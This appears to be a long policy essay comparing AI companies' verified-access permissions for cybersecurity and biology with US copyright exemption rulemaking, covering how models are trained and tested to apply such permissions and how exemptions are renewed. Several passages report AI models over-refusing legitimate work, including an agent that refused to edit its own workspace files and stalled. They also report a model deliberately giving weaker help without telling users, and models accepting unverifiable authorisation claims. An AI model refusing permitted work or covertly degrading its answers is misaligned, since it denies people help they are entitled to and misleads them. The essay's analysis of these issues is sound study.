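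Three forum posts don't establish how often this happens, and OpenAI may have had good reasons it couldn't share. But OpenAI confirms the main complaint on its own troubleshooting page, where it says that if an account remains ineligible, support can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also apologises there for a technical error in the verification process that led it to remove access from some individual users, who had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

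Small security firms can get access from Anthropic more easily than individuals can, but the requirements are still hard to meet. A firm without a well-known accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can supply a recent report, statement of work or client reference. A skilled tester who works alone, or whose business is less than a year old, doesn't meet these requirements. Approved firms also need separate permission to use the model for client work, which is most of what such firms do.

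People outside the United States face further obstacles. Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind accepts only laboratories at American universities, though institutions elsewhere can seek access under a business agreement. Anthropic reviews every application for its top cybersecurity tier with the US government, and an electric utility in another country might reasonably dislike that government's involvement.

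Governments can also block access that a company wants to give. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic not to supply certain advanced models to foreign users without a licence. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that the company withdrew Fable 5 and halted the rollout of Mythos 5, while some members of Project Glasswing kept an earlier version. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, but a foreign hospital that depended on one could have lost access even if it had used the model responsibly.

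The companies have answers to some of this. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company considers the risk that someone could divert an advanced capability or that a government could compel access to it, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible in the US and abroad. In June, it admitted 150 organisations from 15 countries to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

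The risk of diversion is a good reason for care with tools that could shut down a power grid, but not for keeping an independent researcher from analysing malware, which she can do lawfully with other software. For lower-risk work like this, companies should accept more kinds of evidence, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws or a reference from an organisation she has helped.

### Reasons, records, opponents and review

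The Register published her reasons for turning down the AI research exemption, and researchers could use them even though they had lost. AI companies publish their criteria but seldom explain their decisions. Anthropic's October page listed five considerations that might count against an organisation, including the nature of its work and the people it ultimately serves. The current page omits that list but is more specific about the documents an applicant needs.

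Companies have a fair argument for keeping some reasons for refusal secret, since a detailed explanation of a failed identity check would help the next impostor. But telling a firm that its registration is too recent, or that the name on its certificate doesn't match, reveals nothing a criminal could use.

The public record is also incomplete. Anthropic keeps old rules online, including its *Usage Policy* (2024), which it labels as replaced, so anyone can see how the wording has changed. It has also published totals for banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. But applications for verified access are private, unlike petitions to the Copyright Office, and Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. Some of them may not want attackers to know which tools they use, but outsiders can't tell whether the company treats similar applicants alike.

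Anthropic had disclosed in a technical document that its new models would identify requests related to building advanced language models and give less effective help with them, without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, records the outcry that followed in June. Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible, though Willison would have preferred it to drop the restriction. A user who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately poor can't complain, look for another model or show that the rule is wrong.

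That dispute took place in the press and on social media because there was nowhere else to have it. Anthropic consulted outside experts about its biology classifier, but it chose them itself, whereas opponents of a copyright exemption can comment uninvited. Inviting public objections to every request for access would be wasteful and unfair to applicants, but companies could invite them for changes to a whole category. For example, a company that plans to permit more exploit code could publish a draft policy and hear from hospitals that fear attacks as well as from researchers who want the code.

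Review is the weakest protection users have. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* compares AI companies to governments that combine executive, legislative and judicial functions. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cybersecurity programme reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and people whose accounts it bans can appeal to the company. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw cybersecurity access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt at verification, and it can suspend a biology customer at its sole discretion without a refund.

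None of these routes offers review by anyone outside the company. The medical device makers who challenged the repair exemption lost in court, but judges examined the Librarian's reasoning. A rejected AI user can at least try a competitor, which isn't possible with a federal ban. This worked for the researcher whom OpenAI turned away, because Anthropic had already approved them.

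## Training and testing a model to apply conditional permissions

A copyright exemption takes effect when the Librarian publishes it, because users and judges can read the text and apply it. Publishing an AI company's usage policy doesn't change what the model writes, so the model may still refuse a hospital administrator's request that the policy permits. The company has to train the permission into the model or supply it during the conversation, then check that the model follows it.

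### From a written rule to a trained response

Suppose a company lets its model help users check whether a patch for a publicly known flaw works on computers they run or have permission to test. The model may write code that shows whether the flaw is still there, but not code that takes control of the computer or spreads to other computers.

Trainers need example requests that differ only in the facts the rule depends on. In one, the administrator names the hospital's own test server. In another, she names a supplier's server and doesn't mention the supplier's consent. The two requests should otherwise match in length, tone and technical detail. If all the permitted examples were short and polite, the model could score well by approving short, polite requests without learning the rule.

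Next, people or another AI model grade several answers to each request against the policy. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainers show the model good answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes those with higher scores, called rewards, more likely in future. A grader that gives full marks to every refusal of a hacking request will therefore teach the model to refuse even the hacking requests that the policy permits.

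The classifiers around the model must apply the same permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how the company screens for cyberattacks. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The results from both determine whether the exchange is blocked.

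Anthropic wrote a narrow permission into these safeguards when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Users at every access level may now use the model to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. The safeguards still block the same work on compiled binaries, the form in which most commercial software is sold, because attackers more often have only the binary. A classifier can check this condition from the file, but it can't check a user's motives that way. A hospital usually has only the binaries of the software it buys, however, so the rule also blocks some defenders.

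OpenAI used an earlier method, called deliberative alignment, to teach its o1 and o3 models their rules. Trainers attached the relevant policy to a request and told a reasoning model to consult it. They recorded the reasoning and the answer, and a judge model discarded unsafe examples. They then trained the new model on the remaining examples, with the policy removed from the requests, so that it learned to reason about the policy without being shown it. The method still taught the model to choose between complying and refusing.

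### Grading the answer instead of the request

A model's choice between answering and refusing can depend too much on how a request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two differently worded requests for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other.

OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion training, grades what the model's answer would let someone do. The supervised stage teaches three types of response: a direct answer to a harmless request, high-level guidance where the policy restricts the details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement stage, the reward for each answer is

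*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation gets a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting something safer.

With invented scores, the possible answers to a request for exploit code might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
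|---|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A refusal that points to the patch notes | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Steps for confirming that the patch is installed | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| The same steps with some details of the attack | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A working exploit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model learns to favour the steps for confirming the patch. But if the grader gave the answer with attack details 0.8 for safety, that answer would have the highest overall score, 0.72. Small differences in how the grader scores borderline answers can therefore change what the model learns, even if the written policy stays the same.

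A conditional permission would affect this calculation through the safety score. If the policy lets verified testers have a working exploit, the grader should score an answer that provides one as 1 when a verified tester asks and 0 when anyone else does. If both cases get the same score, the model learns to treat all requesters alike.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to fit the new method. The policy now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, rather than on whether the user is seeking advice for wrongdoing. For example, the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

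To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade them. The model with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. On a helpfulness scale of 1 to 4, its safe answers scored slightly higher on benign and dual-use requests and more than a point higher on malicious ones. The gain on malicious requests is less impressive than it sounds, because adding general safety advice to a bare refusal raises its score from 1 to 2.

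Human reviewers also compared the two models on a sample of 2,000 prompts. They rated 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent. This is better evidence than the automatic grades, because the reviewers hadn't seen the policy that OpenAI had trained the new model to follow.

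The differences were larger between the production models. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use requests. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. But GPT-5 was a newer and more capable model, so the differences can't all be attributed to safe-completion training.

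High-level answers may not be safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. On the dual-use versions, answers that stayed on the risky subject but left out the procedure were often unsafe, since a general explanation can still reveal a weak point. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and did it concretely were much less likely to be unsafe. The administrator would probably prefer this too, because steps for confirming her patch are more useful to her than an explanation of the attack.

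Safe-completion training reduces the number of people who need an exemption, but some people still need one. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the pyrotechnics request that o3 had answered, it withheld the figures and recommended consulting manufacturers' data sheets and working under a licensed pyrotechnician. A licensed pyrotechnician would presumably have got the same answer.

### Supplying the policy at run time

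A company can also give the model a different policy for each customer, in the instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary et al., 2024) presents a way to train a model to follow such policies. One of its example policies, for a video game studio, allows scenes with blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

Risky content was sorted into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. Each category could be permitted or forbidden, which gives 256 combinations, and ten templates turned these into 2,560 written policies. Each training request was paired with four combinations, chosen so that some allowed the request and others forbade it. The model therefore couldn't learn a fixed response to the request and had to use the policy.

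The researchers then collected varied answers and gave each one a small penalty for a permitted risk, a medium penalty for failing to address the request, and a large penalty for a forbidden risk. A violent scene therefore scores better than a refusal if the policy allows violence, and worse if it doesn't. They first trained the model to imitate the better answers, then used 122,000 pairs to train it to prefer them over worse ones.

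The results for a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, show both the benefit and the cost:

| Policies tested | Method | Helpful and within the policy | Helpful but against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | Policy in the instructions only | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Like those in training | Policy plus the new training | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| With unfamiliar risk categories | Policy in the instructions only | 14.7% | 2.9% |
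| With unfamiliar risk categories | Policy plus the new training | 42.8% | 8.0% |

The training more than doubled both the useful answers and the violations. A publisher of crime novels might accept that trade-off, but a company deciding who may get help with viruses shouldn't. Without the second stage of training, violations of familiar policies reached 17.2 per cent, so the model evidently needed to see bad answers as well as good ones.

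They also wrote 200 test requests by hand for five realistic customers. Human graders judged 77 per cent of the trained model's answers to be helpful and within the policy, and 8 per cent to be helpful but against it. The model broke the policy most often when only part of a request was permitted. Only 21 requests were of this kind, so the exact rate is unreliable, but such requests are common under a conditional permission. For example, the administrator might ask for a check and an exploit in the same message.

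Larger models now follow instructions much better than this one did in 2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The rule about who may write the policy still matters. Zhang and colleagues would accept policies only from authorised people at the customer, such as its safety experts, and the model's provider would review and edit each one. End users would get the adapted model but couldn't change its policy.

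### What over-refusal tests leave out

Researchers built the first over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that refused safe requests because they contained alarming words. Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench, released by Justin Cui and colleagues in 2024, has 80,000 machine-written prompts that seem harmful but aren't.

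Recent models rarely fail simple tests of this kind. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on benign requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34 per cent with the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service. That prompt also raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled harmlessly from 94.67 to 99.53 per cent, which looks like a good trade-off.

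But Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the public version. It expects those classifiers to keep blocking some benign and borderline cybersecurity work, because it chose a wide safety margin for a more capable model. The administrator could therefore get refusals that the figure of zero doesn't include.

A test of the complete system has to record which part answered. When a classifier flagged a request to the earlier Fable 5, programmers using the model through Anthropic's direct interface got a refusal. In Claude Code, the company's coding tool, the system switched to the older Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Testers who read only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

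Testers also need to measure how a model handles harmful requests, because it can avoid over-refusal by helping everyone. Anthropic found that its Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. In a later test with 61 malicious and 61 legitimate requests, each tried ten times, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 per cent of the malicious attempts and helped with 98.4 per cent of the legitimate ones. Opus 5 refused fewer of the malicious attempts, 83.6 per cent, but helped with more of the legitimate ones, 99.7 per cent. Neither model did better on both measures, so a company has to decide which kind of mistake does more harm.

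A single refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares 19 models on biology prompts at different levels of risk, and uses Youden's J to measure how well each model tells the levels apart. J is the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of benign ones it refuses. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that refuses half of both has the same overall refusal rate as one that refuses 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 10 per cent of the benign ones, but the first has a J of 0 and the second a J of 0.8. The benchmark also grades partial compliance, because a model can leave out what a scientist needs without refusing outright.

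OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needless warnings. OpenAI also ran these tests on the model without its outer safeguards. The main benchmark uses difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly, so its error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can over-refuse in ways that single questions don't reveal. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally wrongly treated files in its own workspace as suspicious outside code, refused to edit them, and made no progress. An agent working alone may stop after such a mistake because there is no user to correct it, as there would be in a chat.

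### When explaining the purpose backfires

Someone whose request qualifies for a permission would naturally mention the fact that qualifies it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that requests mentioning such a fact were refused more often. The study analysed 2,390 real prompts from a US college competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models, all from 2024, refused 12.2 per cent of them.

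The models refused 21.8 per cent of the prompts that mentioned authorisation (for instance, that the user was on the defending team) and 11.6 per cent of the others. Students may have been more likely to mention authorisation when asking for something sensitive, so the researchers rewrote the prompts without it. Refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent, which suggests that mentioning authorisation caused some of the refusals. The evidence isn't perfect, because the researchers identified both refusals and authorisation by searching for patterns of words, and their search terms for authorisation included "training".

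*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found the same effect in four small open models, which refused harmless prompts from OR-Bench more often when an unverifiable claim of authority was added. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, which is hard to explain if the models were making a considered judgement about authority. A court or law firm that explains its work to such a model could get more refusals.

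Campbell and colleagues suggest that the claim marks the request as sensitive or resembles the false claims attackers make. Some extra suspicion is reasonable if attackers make such claims more often than honest users, as in the earlier example of claimed security jobs. But it doesn't help a student who is telling the truth.

Training the model to believe such claims would make misuse easier. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and counted this against Mythos 5.1 in its alignment assessment. A company that wants fewer refusals without more misuse needs to give the model better evidence of authorisation.

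Models respond to some kinds of context more than others. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests for help in getting round a rule. Models helped in 4.2 per cent of ordinary cases, and in 24.6 per cent of cases where the context showed the rule to be unjust, absurd or illegitimate. For requests that required no dangerous knowledge, the figures were 7.1 and 40.4 per cent, and for Claude Opus 4.6 they were 1.4 and 50.2 per cent. The models used the context, but overall they still did not help in most of the cases where it discredited the rule.

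By contrast, a more innocent purpose made little difference to requests for help with scientific misconduct. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), researchers changed the stated goal from misleading others to improving a document, and refusals by eight models fell only from 44.2 to 41 per cent. With 13 requests, that difference could easily be due to chance. Refusals changed much more, rising from 52 to 88 per cent, when the researchers asked whether the act was acceptable instead of asking for help with it. The misconduct was the same whatever the stated goal, so it is reassuring that a better excuse didn't get much more help. But a model that responds more to the form of a request than to its purpose could also misapply a permission that depends on purpose.

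A permission can depend on the content of a request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), partly funded by the UK AI Security Institute, proposes judging each request on several features that affect whether the answer helps attackers or defenders more. It argues against refusing whole topics. Anthropic's distinction between source code and binaries is a simple rule of this type.

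Account checks and a user's earlier requests can provide information that the content of a request doesn't, and an attacker can't remove that information by rewording one message. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and it has a system that combines warning signs from several conversations.

These signals can also be wrong. A professional security tester's history looks a lot like an attacker's, so a risk flag could be applied to the people a permission was written for. Their verified status needs to count against the flag, and it should reach the model through a channel that users can't write to. Trainers then need pairs of examples in which one user has the status and another only claims it. Otherwise, the model may treat the company's confirmation as just another claim.

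### A matched-request test for one permission

To find out whether a model applies a permission, a company can write sets of requests that differ only in whether the permission covers them. For the patch-checking rule, one set might look like this:

| Version | Request | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the permission | A check for the flaw on the hospital's own server | Write the check |
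| Just outside it | The same check on a supplier's server, without the supplier's consent | Withhold the check and suggest asking the supplier to run it |
| Inside in wording only | A "patch check" on the hospital's own server that would also take control of the machine | Withhold the part that takes control and offer an ordinary check |

OpenSafeIntent is a good model for building the prompt sets. It holds the subject, type of task and level of detail fixed within each set and includes four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Four people reviewed the resulting prompts. But its malicious prompts have obvious intent, and a test of a permission also needs requests that use the permission's vocabulary to ask for something it doesn't cover.

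The company should score whole sets as well as single answers. If a model handles each of the three versions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right in 73 per cent of sets. Uppaal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was more often safe across whole sets.

To avoid doubt about the results, a company should use people or a model other than the one being tested to write the prompts and grade the answers. In OpenSafeIntent, GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and ranked first for safe and helpful answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and ranked second. Both are strong models, so this may be a coincidence.

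The test should run in this order:

1. Several people who know the policy label each request as covered or not, without seeing one another's labels.
2. Testers run the model alone, then with the text of the permission in its instructions, then with all the classifiers and account checks switched on.
3. Graders judge what each answer would let the user do, and whether any refusal was justified. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents, has separate labels for needless refusals and for those that a policy or a missing approval required.
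4. Testers record which layer produced each refusal, and keep the test sets out of the training data.

With 120 sets, an observed error rate of 10 per cent has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Running the same requests ten times would show whether the model answers consistently, but it wouldn't make up for a narrow choice of requests.

The pattern of errors then indicates what to fix. The figures below are invented, and "helps" means that the model gives the assistance the permission is about:

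| Problem | Reviewers agree on the label | Model alone helps: inside | Just outside | Inside in wording only | Full system helps: inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% | 4% | 5% | 93% |
| Rule too vague | 68% | 70% | 45% | 40% | 68% |
| Training too coarse: model reacts to the topic | 97% | 25% | 3% | 2% | 24% |
| Training too coarse: model reacts to the permission's wording | 97% | 95% | 30% | 85% | 93% |
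| Classifier too strict | 97% | 95% | 4% | 5% | 50% |

If the reviewers disagree, the rule is too vague and more training won't help, because the graders will disagree too. The disputed requests usually show which words are unclear. If reviewers differ over whether an email from the supplier counts as permission to test, for example, the company should define permission. The Acting Register dealt with a similar problem in 2018 when she deleted the word "controlled" from the security research exemption.

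If the reviewers agree but the model doesn't follow the rule, the training is probably too coarse. A model that refuses all three versions has learned to avoid the topic. One that helps whenever the request contains the right phrases has learned the permission's wording but not its limits, and answers that change between paraphrases of the same request point to the same fault. If the errors mostly disappear in the run with the permission in the model's instructions, the model can apply the rule but training hasn't taught it to do so without them. The company can keep the permission in the instructions while it trains on more matched examples.

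If the model alone gives the right answers and the full system blocks them, the classifier is too strict. Retraining the model would waste effort and might make it worse. The company should add the wrongly blocked requests to the classifier's training data as permitted examples, then rerun the other two versions to check that the classifier still blocks them.

A real model may have all of these problems at once. The company should fix the rule first, because the labels for both the training examples and the classifier depend on it.

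## Renewal, expiry and the cost of the process

A model can apply a permission correctly long after the permission has gone out of date. Congress guarded against the same problem in section 1201. An exemption granted in the triennial rulemaking ends after three years unless the Librarian of Congress adopts it again, however well it has worked.

### From full re-argument to a signed form

Until 2015, people who relied on an exemption had to prove the case for it again in every round. Documentary makers won permission to take short clips from DVDs in 2010, then returned in 2012 and 2015 with lawyers and new evidence. The film studios' trade association and the body that licenses Blu-ray encryption were among their opponents each time. Users could also end up with narrower permission than in the previous round, as phone owners did in 2012.

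The Office introduced a shortcut called streamlined renewal in the round that ended in 2018. It had concluded in its 2017 study that the law requires a new decision for each three-year period, under the same standard of proof, but not new evidence. The Register can rely on the old record if she finds it still reliable. In the 2018 round, supporters asked to renew every existing exemption, nobody offered meaningful opposition, and the Register recommended renewing them all, according to the Federal Register (2023).

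A petitioner now fills in one short form per exemption and swears that, as far as she knows, nothing material has changed. The U.S. Copyright Office considers a change material if it significantly alters the conditions that justified the exemption, such as the court decisions that made the use look lawful. Anyone who can truthfully sign may petition, including people who took no part in earlier rounds.

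Petitioners can't use the form to change an exemption's wording. The Office treats any change, even one meant only to clarify the text, as a request for a new exemption, so petitioners have a good reason to leave clumsy wording alone. The Organization for Transformative Works, which represents fans who make videos from existing films, asked in 2021 and again in the 2024 round to restore the simpler text of 2010, and the Register refused both times.

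The short form can also keep an exemption going on very little evidence. Bobette Buster, a documentary producer, has relied for years on an exemption for film clips in multimedia e-books. The Office noticed that the petitioners filed much the same petition each round, saying only that she was still working on her series. It suggested that next time they describe her progress or name somebody else who uses the exemption. It still renewed the exemption, which was reasonable because nobody objected and a rarely used exemption does little harm.

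### The exemption nobody asked to keep

In 2021 the Librarian exempted players with physical disabilities who need to get past a video game's lock to use alternative controllers or input software. Petitions to renew the exemption were due in July 2023. The Office received 38 renewal petitions, which covered all 26 existing exemptions except this one. Kelvin Hammond, an individual commenter, asked the Office to renew it after the deadline. The Register noted his late comment in a footnote but did not accept it as a petition. The exemption ended on 28 October 2024.

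The Register said that she could not recommend renewing the exemption for disabled players without a petition. She did not claim that they had stopped needing it, and she repeated her support for a permanent accessibility exemption, which only Congress can enact. The U.S. Copyright Office added that asking for a renewal is "not an onerous process".

The form is short, but somebody has to know that the exemption exists, that it is about to expire, and when the petition is due, so a missing petition is poor evidence that nobody needs an exemption. The Office needs some basis for trusting the old record, and a sworn statement from a user is a sensible one. But it knew of the gap by October 2023, a year before the Register made her recommendation. It could have asked in that month's public notice whether anyone could sign the declaration, and Hammond might have signed.

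The exemption is also missing from the U.S. Copyright Office's list of renewals for 2026, because petitioners can renew only exemptions that are still in force. Two paragraphs and a signature would have been enough to renew it before it expired, but anyone who wants it back must now file a new petition and go through the full sixteen-month process.

### Weinberg's count

Michael Weinberg's April 2026 study for the Engelberg Center, *Unbalanced Interests*, examines what the exemption process costs and what the ban achieves. Weinberg identified everyone who took part in the 2024 round, sorted them by type, and recorded whether they or their members stood to gain financially. He then searched legal databases for lawsuits with a claim under section 1201(a)(1), the ban on breaking locks.

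He found 96 participants, who submitted more than 1,000 pages between them:

| Side | Direct financial stake | No direct financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of exemptions | 16 | 62 |
| Opponents | 16 | 2 |

In a later blog post, Weinberg estimates that the work probably took more than 10,000 hours, or a little over 100 hours per participant. This is a guess, since most participants don't record their hours. Many of the supporters had free help from law school clinics, which also spent time on the process.

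He counts 22 renewal petitions and nine new requests, but the Federal Register (2024) records 38 and eleven. The Office sorted the eleven new requests into seven classes and split two of those in half, which explains his count of nine. The official figures are the ones to use, and they show a slightly heavier workload than his do.

A few of Weinberg's classifications are also debatable. He lists the American Farm Bureau Federation as having no financial stake, although its members save money when they can repair their own tractors, and does the same for the Hacking Policy Council, a coalition of companies. Reclassifying both would still leave 60 of the 78 supporters without a stake, so the pattern holds. Weinberg isn't neutral either, since he has repeatedly petitioned for an exemption that lets owners of 3D printers use third-party materials, and he appears in his own list of supporters.

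He also calculates that documentary makers' requests between 2010 and 2021 drew over 1,200 pages of comments from more than 70 parties. This figure is less useful for measuring the burden of renewal, because the Office was renewing the existing exemption by the short form by 2018, so many of the later pages must concern requests to widen it.

### What 34 lawsuits can and cannot show

Weinberg found 34 lawsuits with a claim under the ban:

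| Subject | Lawsuits |
|---|---|
| Unlicensed engineering software | 8 |
| Photographs | 4 |
| Video games, mostly cheating programs | 6 |
| Retransmission of satellite television | 1 |
| Other disputes, including one over an inheritance | 15 |

He thinks only twelve of the cases, those about engineering software and photographs, are close to the law's purpose. Even twelve may be too many, because the photographers struggled to identify a lock. One relied on having disabled the right-click menu on a web page. One company, Dassault Systèmes, brought five of the eight software cases.

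The study's main text starts the count in October 2018, but its list of cases starts in October 2021. The exemptions it examines were in effect from 28 October 2021 to 28 October 2024, so the correct period is those three years. The list also includes a dispute that began in 2013 and a complaint from November 2024, so the total of 34 is approximate.

In all twelve cases the owner also sued for copyright infringement. Two ended in the owner's favour, eight settled confidentially, and two were still open when the study went to press. No owner publicly won on the lock-breaking claim after losing on infringement. Weinberg infers that the ban gives copyright owners little they didn't already have.

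His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that owners seldom need the ban once they are suing an infringer. It doesn't show how the ban affects people who never get to court, including those who obey it and so give owners no reason to sue. Copyright owners can also enforce the ban with private threats, which a legal database doesn't record. They have threatened one of the researchers behind the security exemption over his work on voting software. The study also leaves out lawsuits brought only under the separate bans on supplying tools, which owners may prefer because one supplier can serve thousands of users.

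Weinberg's petition for 3D printers is good evidence that the ban has an effect even without lawsuits. He told the Office in 2023 that more companies had begun to sell materials for other firms' printers because the exemption had assured them and their customers that they weren't breaking the law. If he is right, the ban was holding back a lawful market even though his study lists no lawsuit about printer materials.

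Deterrence could therefore strengthen his case or weaken it, depending on how much harm the ban does by stopping lawful projects and how much good it does by stopping piracy. Researchers could learn more by comparing markets before and after an exemption, or by asking companies and users about threats they never made public. Without such research, the number of lawsuits is weak evidence about the ban as a whole.

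### The copyright owners' defence

Copyright owners value the ban because it protects services that depend on locks. A studio can rent out a film for a weekend at a low price only if the file stops playing on Monday. The studio would much rather prevent people from breaking the lock than win damages once copies are circulating. Congress accepted this argument in 1998, and it also wanted to implement two international copyright treaties.

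Copyright owners can also defend the expiry date, because an exemption may rest on users being unable to buy what they need, and that can change. In 2023 the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption opposed renewing the exemption for academics who analyse large collections of films, saying that licences for such work were now available. The Register replied that they had made the same argument in 2021, when researchers still couldn't license films in the quantities they needed. She renewed the exemption, but better evidence of a new market could have changed the result.

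Opponents of most exemptions no longer fight their renewal. The film, music and video game associations told the Office that they objected only to the new wording of the exemption for noncommercial videos, not to keeping it as it stood. Owners could fairly say that the process now places little burden on them or anyone else once an exemption is established, but that is also a reason to stop requiring volunteers to request renewals that nobody opposes.

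The argument for the ban is convincing for films and games, which people would pay for if they couldn't pirate them, but much weaker for tractor software, which nobody wants to pirate.

### Proposals for reform

Weinberg offers Congress four options. The most drastic is to repeal the ban on breaking locks. Repeal would end the rulemaking, but the bans on supplying tools would remain. The film professor could legally decrypt her DVD, but nobody could legally sell her the program to do it. Congress would also have to explain how the United States still met its treaty obligations.

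A second option is to punish circumvention only when it is connected to infringement, which is how the Federal Circuit already reads the law. The professor would no longer need an exemption, and studios could still sue pirates. But owners would have to contest each user's purpose after the lock was broken, the same problem that deterred Congress from adopting a general exception in 1998.

Weinberg also suggests paying the nonprofits and academics who represent the public. This would help with new requests, such as the sports-streaming petition that failed after its author dropped out. But someone would have to decide which groups to pay, and copyright owners would surely argue about that too.

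His most practical proposal is to let the Office renew exemptions on its own initiative unless it receives substantive opposition. He calculates that this would have cut the number of participants in 2024 from 96 to 63. It would also have saved the accessibility exemption. The Office would still check for changes in the law and the market, and opponents could still object. Congress should adopt this proposal even if it rejects the others, because owners would lose only the chance to benefit from a missed deadline.

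No such change will come in time for the current round. In August 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy, which had won the smart TV exemption, began its renewal announcement with "It's that time again". The U.S. Copyright Office received 43 renewal petitions, including the Conservancy's, covering all 27 existing exemptions. The Register intends to recommend readopting 26 of them until October 2030. The other, for medical device repair, drew meaningful opposition and is now in one of the ten classes open for full argument. Supporters' comments on those classes are due on 7 December 2026, and oppositions and replies follow in February and March 2027.

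### How often should a company review an AI permission?

AI models can change a lot in three years, so the same permission can come to give people more than it did at first. Suppose a company lets its model help anyone look for flaws in software. A weak model might point out a few suspicious lines, while a later one might answer the same request with a working attack.

Companies already revise their rules faster than the Librarian does. OpenAI published dated versions of its Model Spec in February, April, September, October and December 2025. Versions of Anthropic's usage policy took effect in June 2024, September 2025 and November 2026. The rules closest to dangerous capabilities change faster still, often when a new model is released. Anthropic, for example, began allowing searches for flaws in source code when it released Opus 5, and rewrote the rules of its biology classifier over several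 weeks.

These dates show when companies changed their documents, but a company can publish a new version of its policy without reconsidering each permission in it. A user can't tell whether staff checked an old sentence last month and kept it, or whether nobody has read it since 2024.

A company could start a review in three ways:

| What starts the review | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
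| A fixed expiry date | Permissions that everybody has forgotten | A change soon after the last review |
| The release of a new model | New abilities in the company's own model | Changes elsewhere, such as a new patch or a rival's model |
| An incident | Misuse that nobody predicted | Honest users whom the model refuses; harm too severe to wait for |

Reviewing rules only on fixed dates delays the response to new facts. If the facts are equally likely to change at any time, the average wait for the next review is half the interval between reviews. That is eighteen months under a three-year rule, but about six weeks if an AI company reviews permissions with each new model and releases one every three months.

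Streamlined renewal could greatly reduce the work of reviewing every permission at each release. Suppose a company has 200 permissions and a full review of one takes twenty hours. With four releases a year, full reviews would take 16,000 hours. If staff instead spend an hour checking each permission for material changes, and fully review only the 5 per cent that fail the check, the total falls to 1,600 hours. That is slightly more than the 1,330 or so hours a year needed to fully review every permission once every three years, but the company would find problems much sooner.

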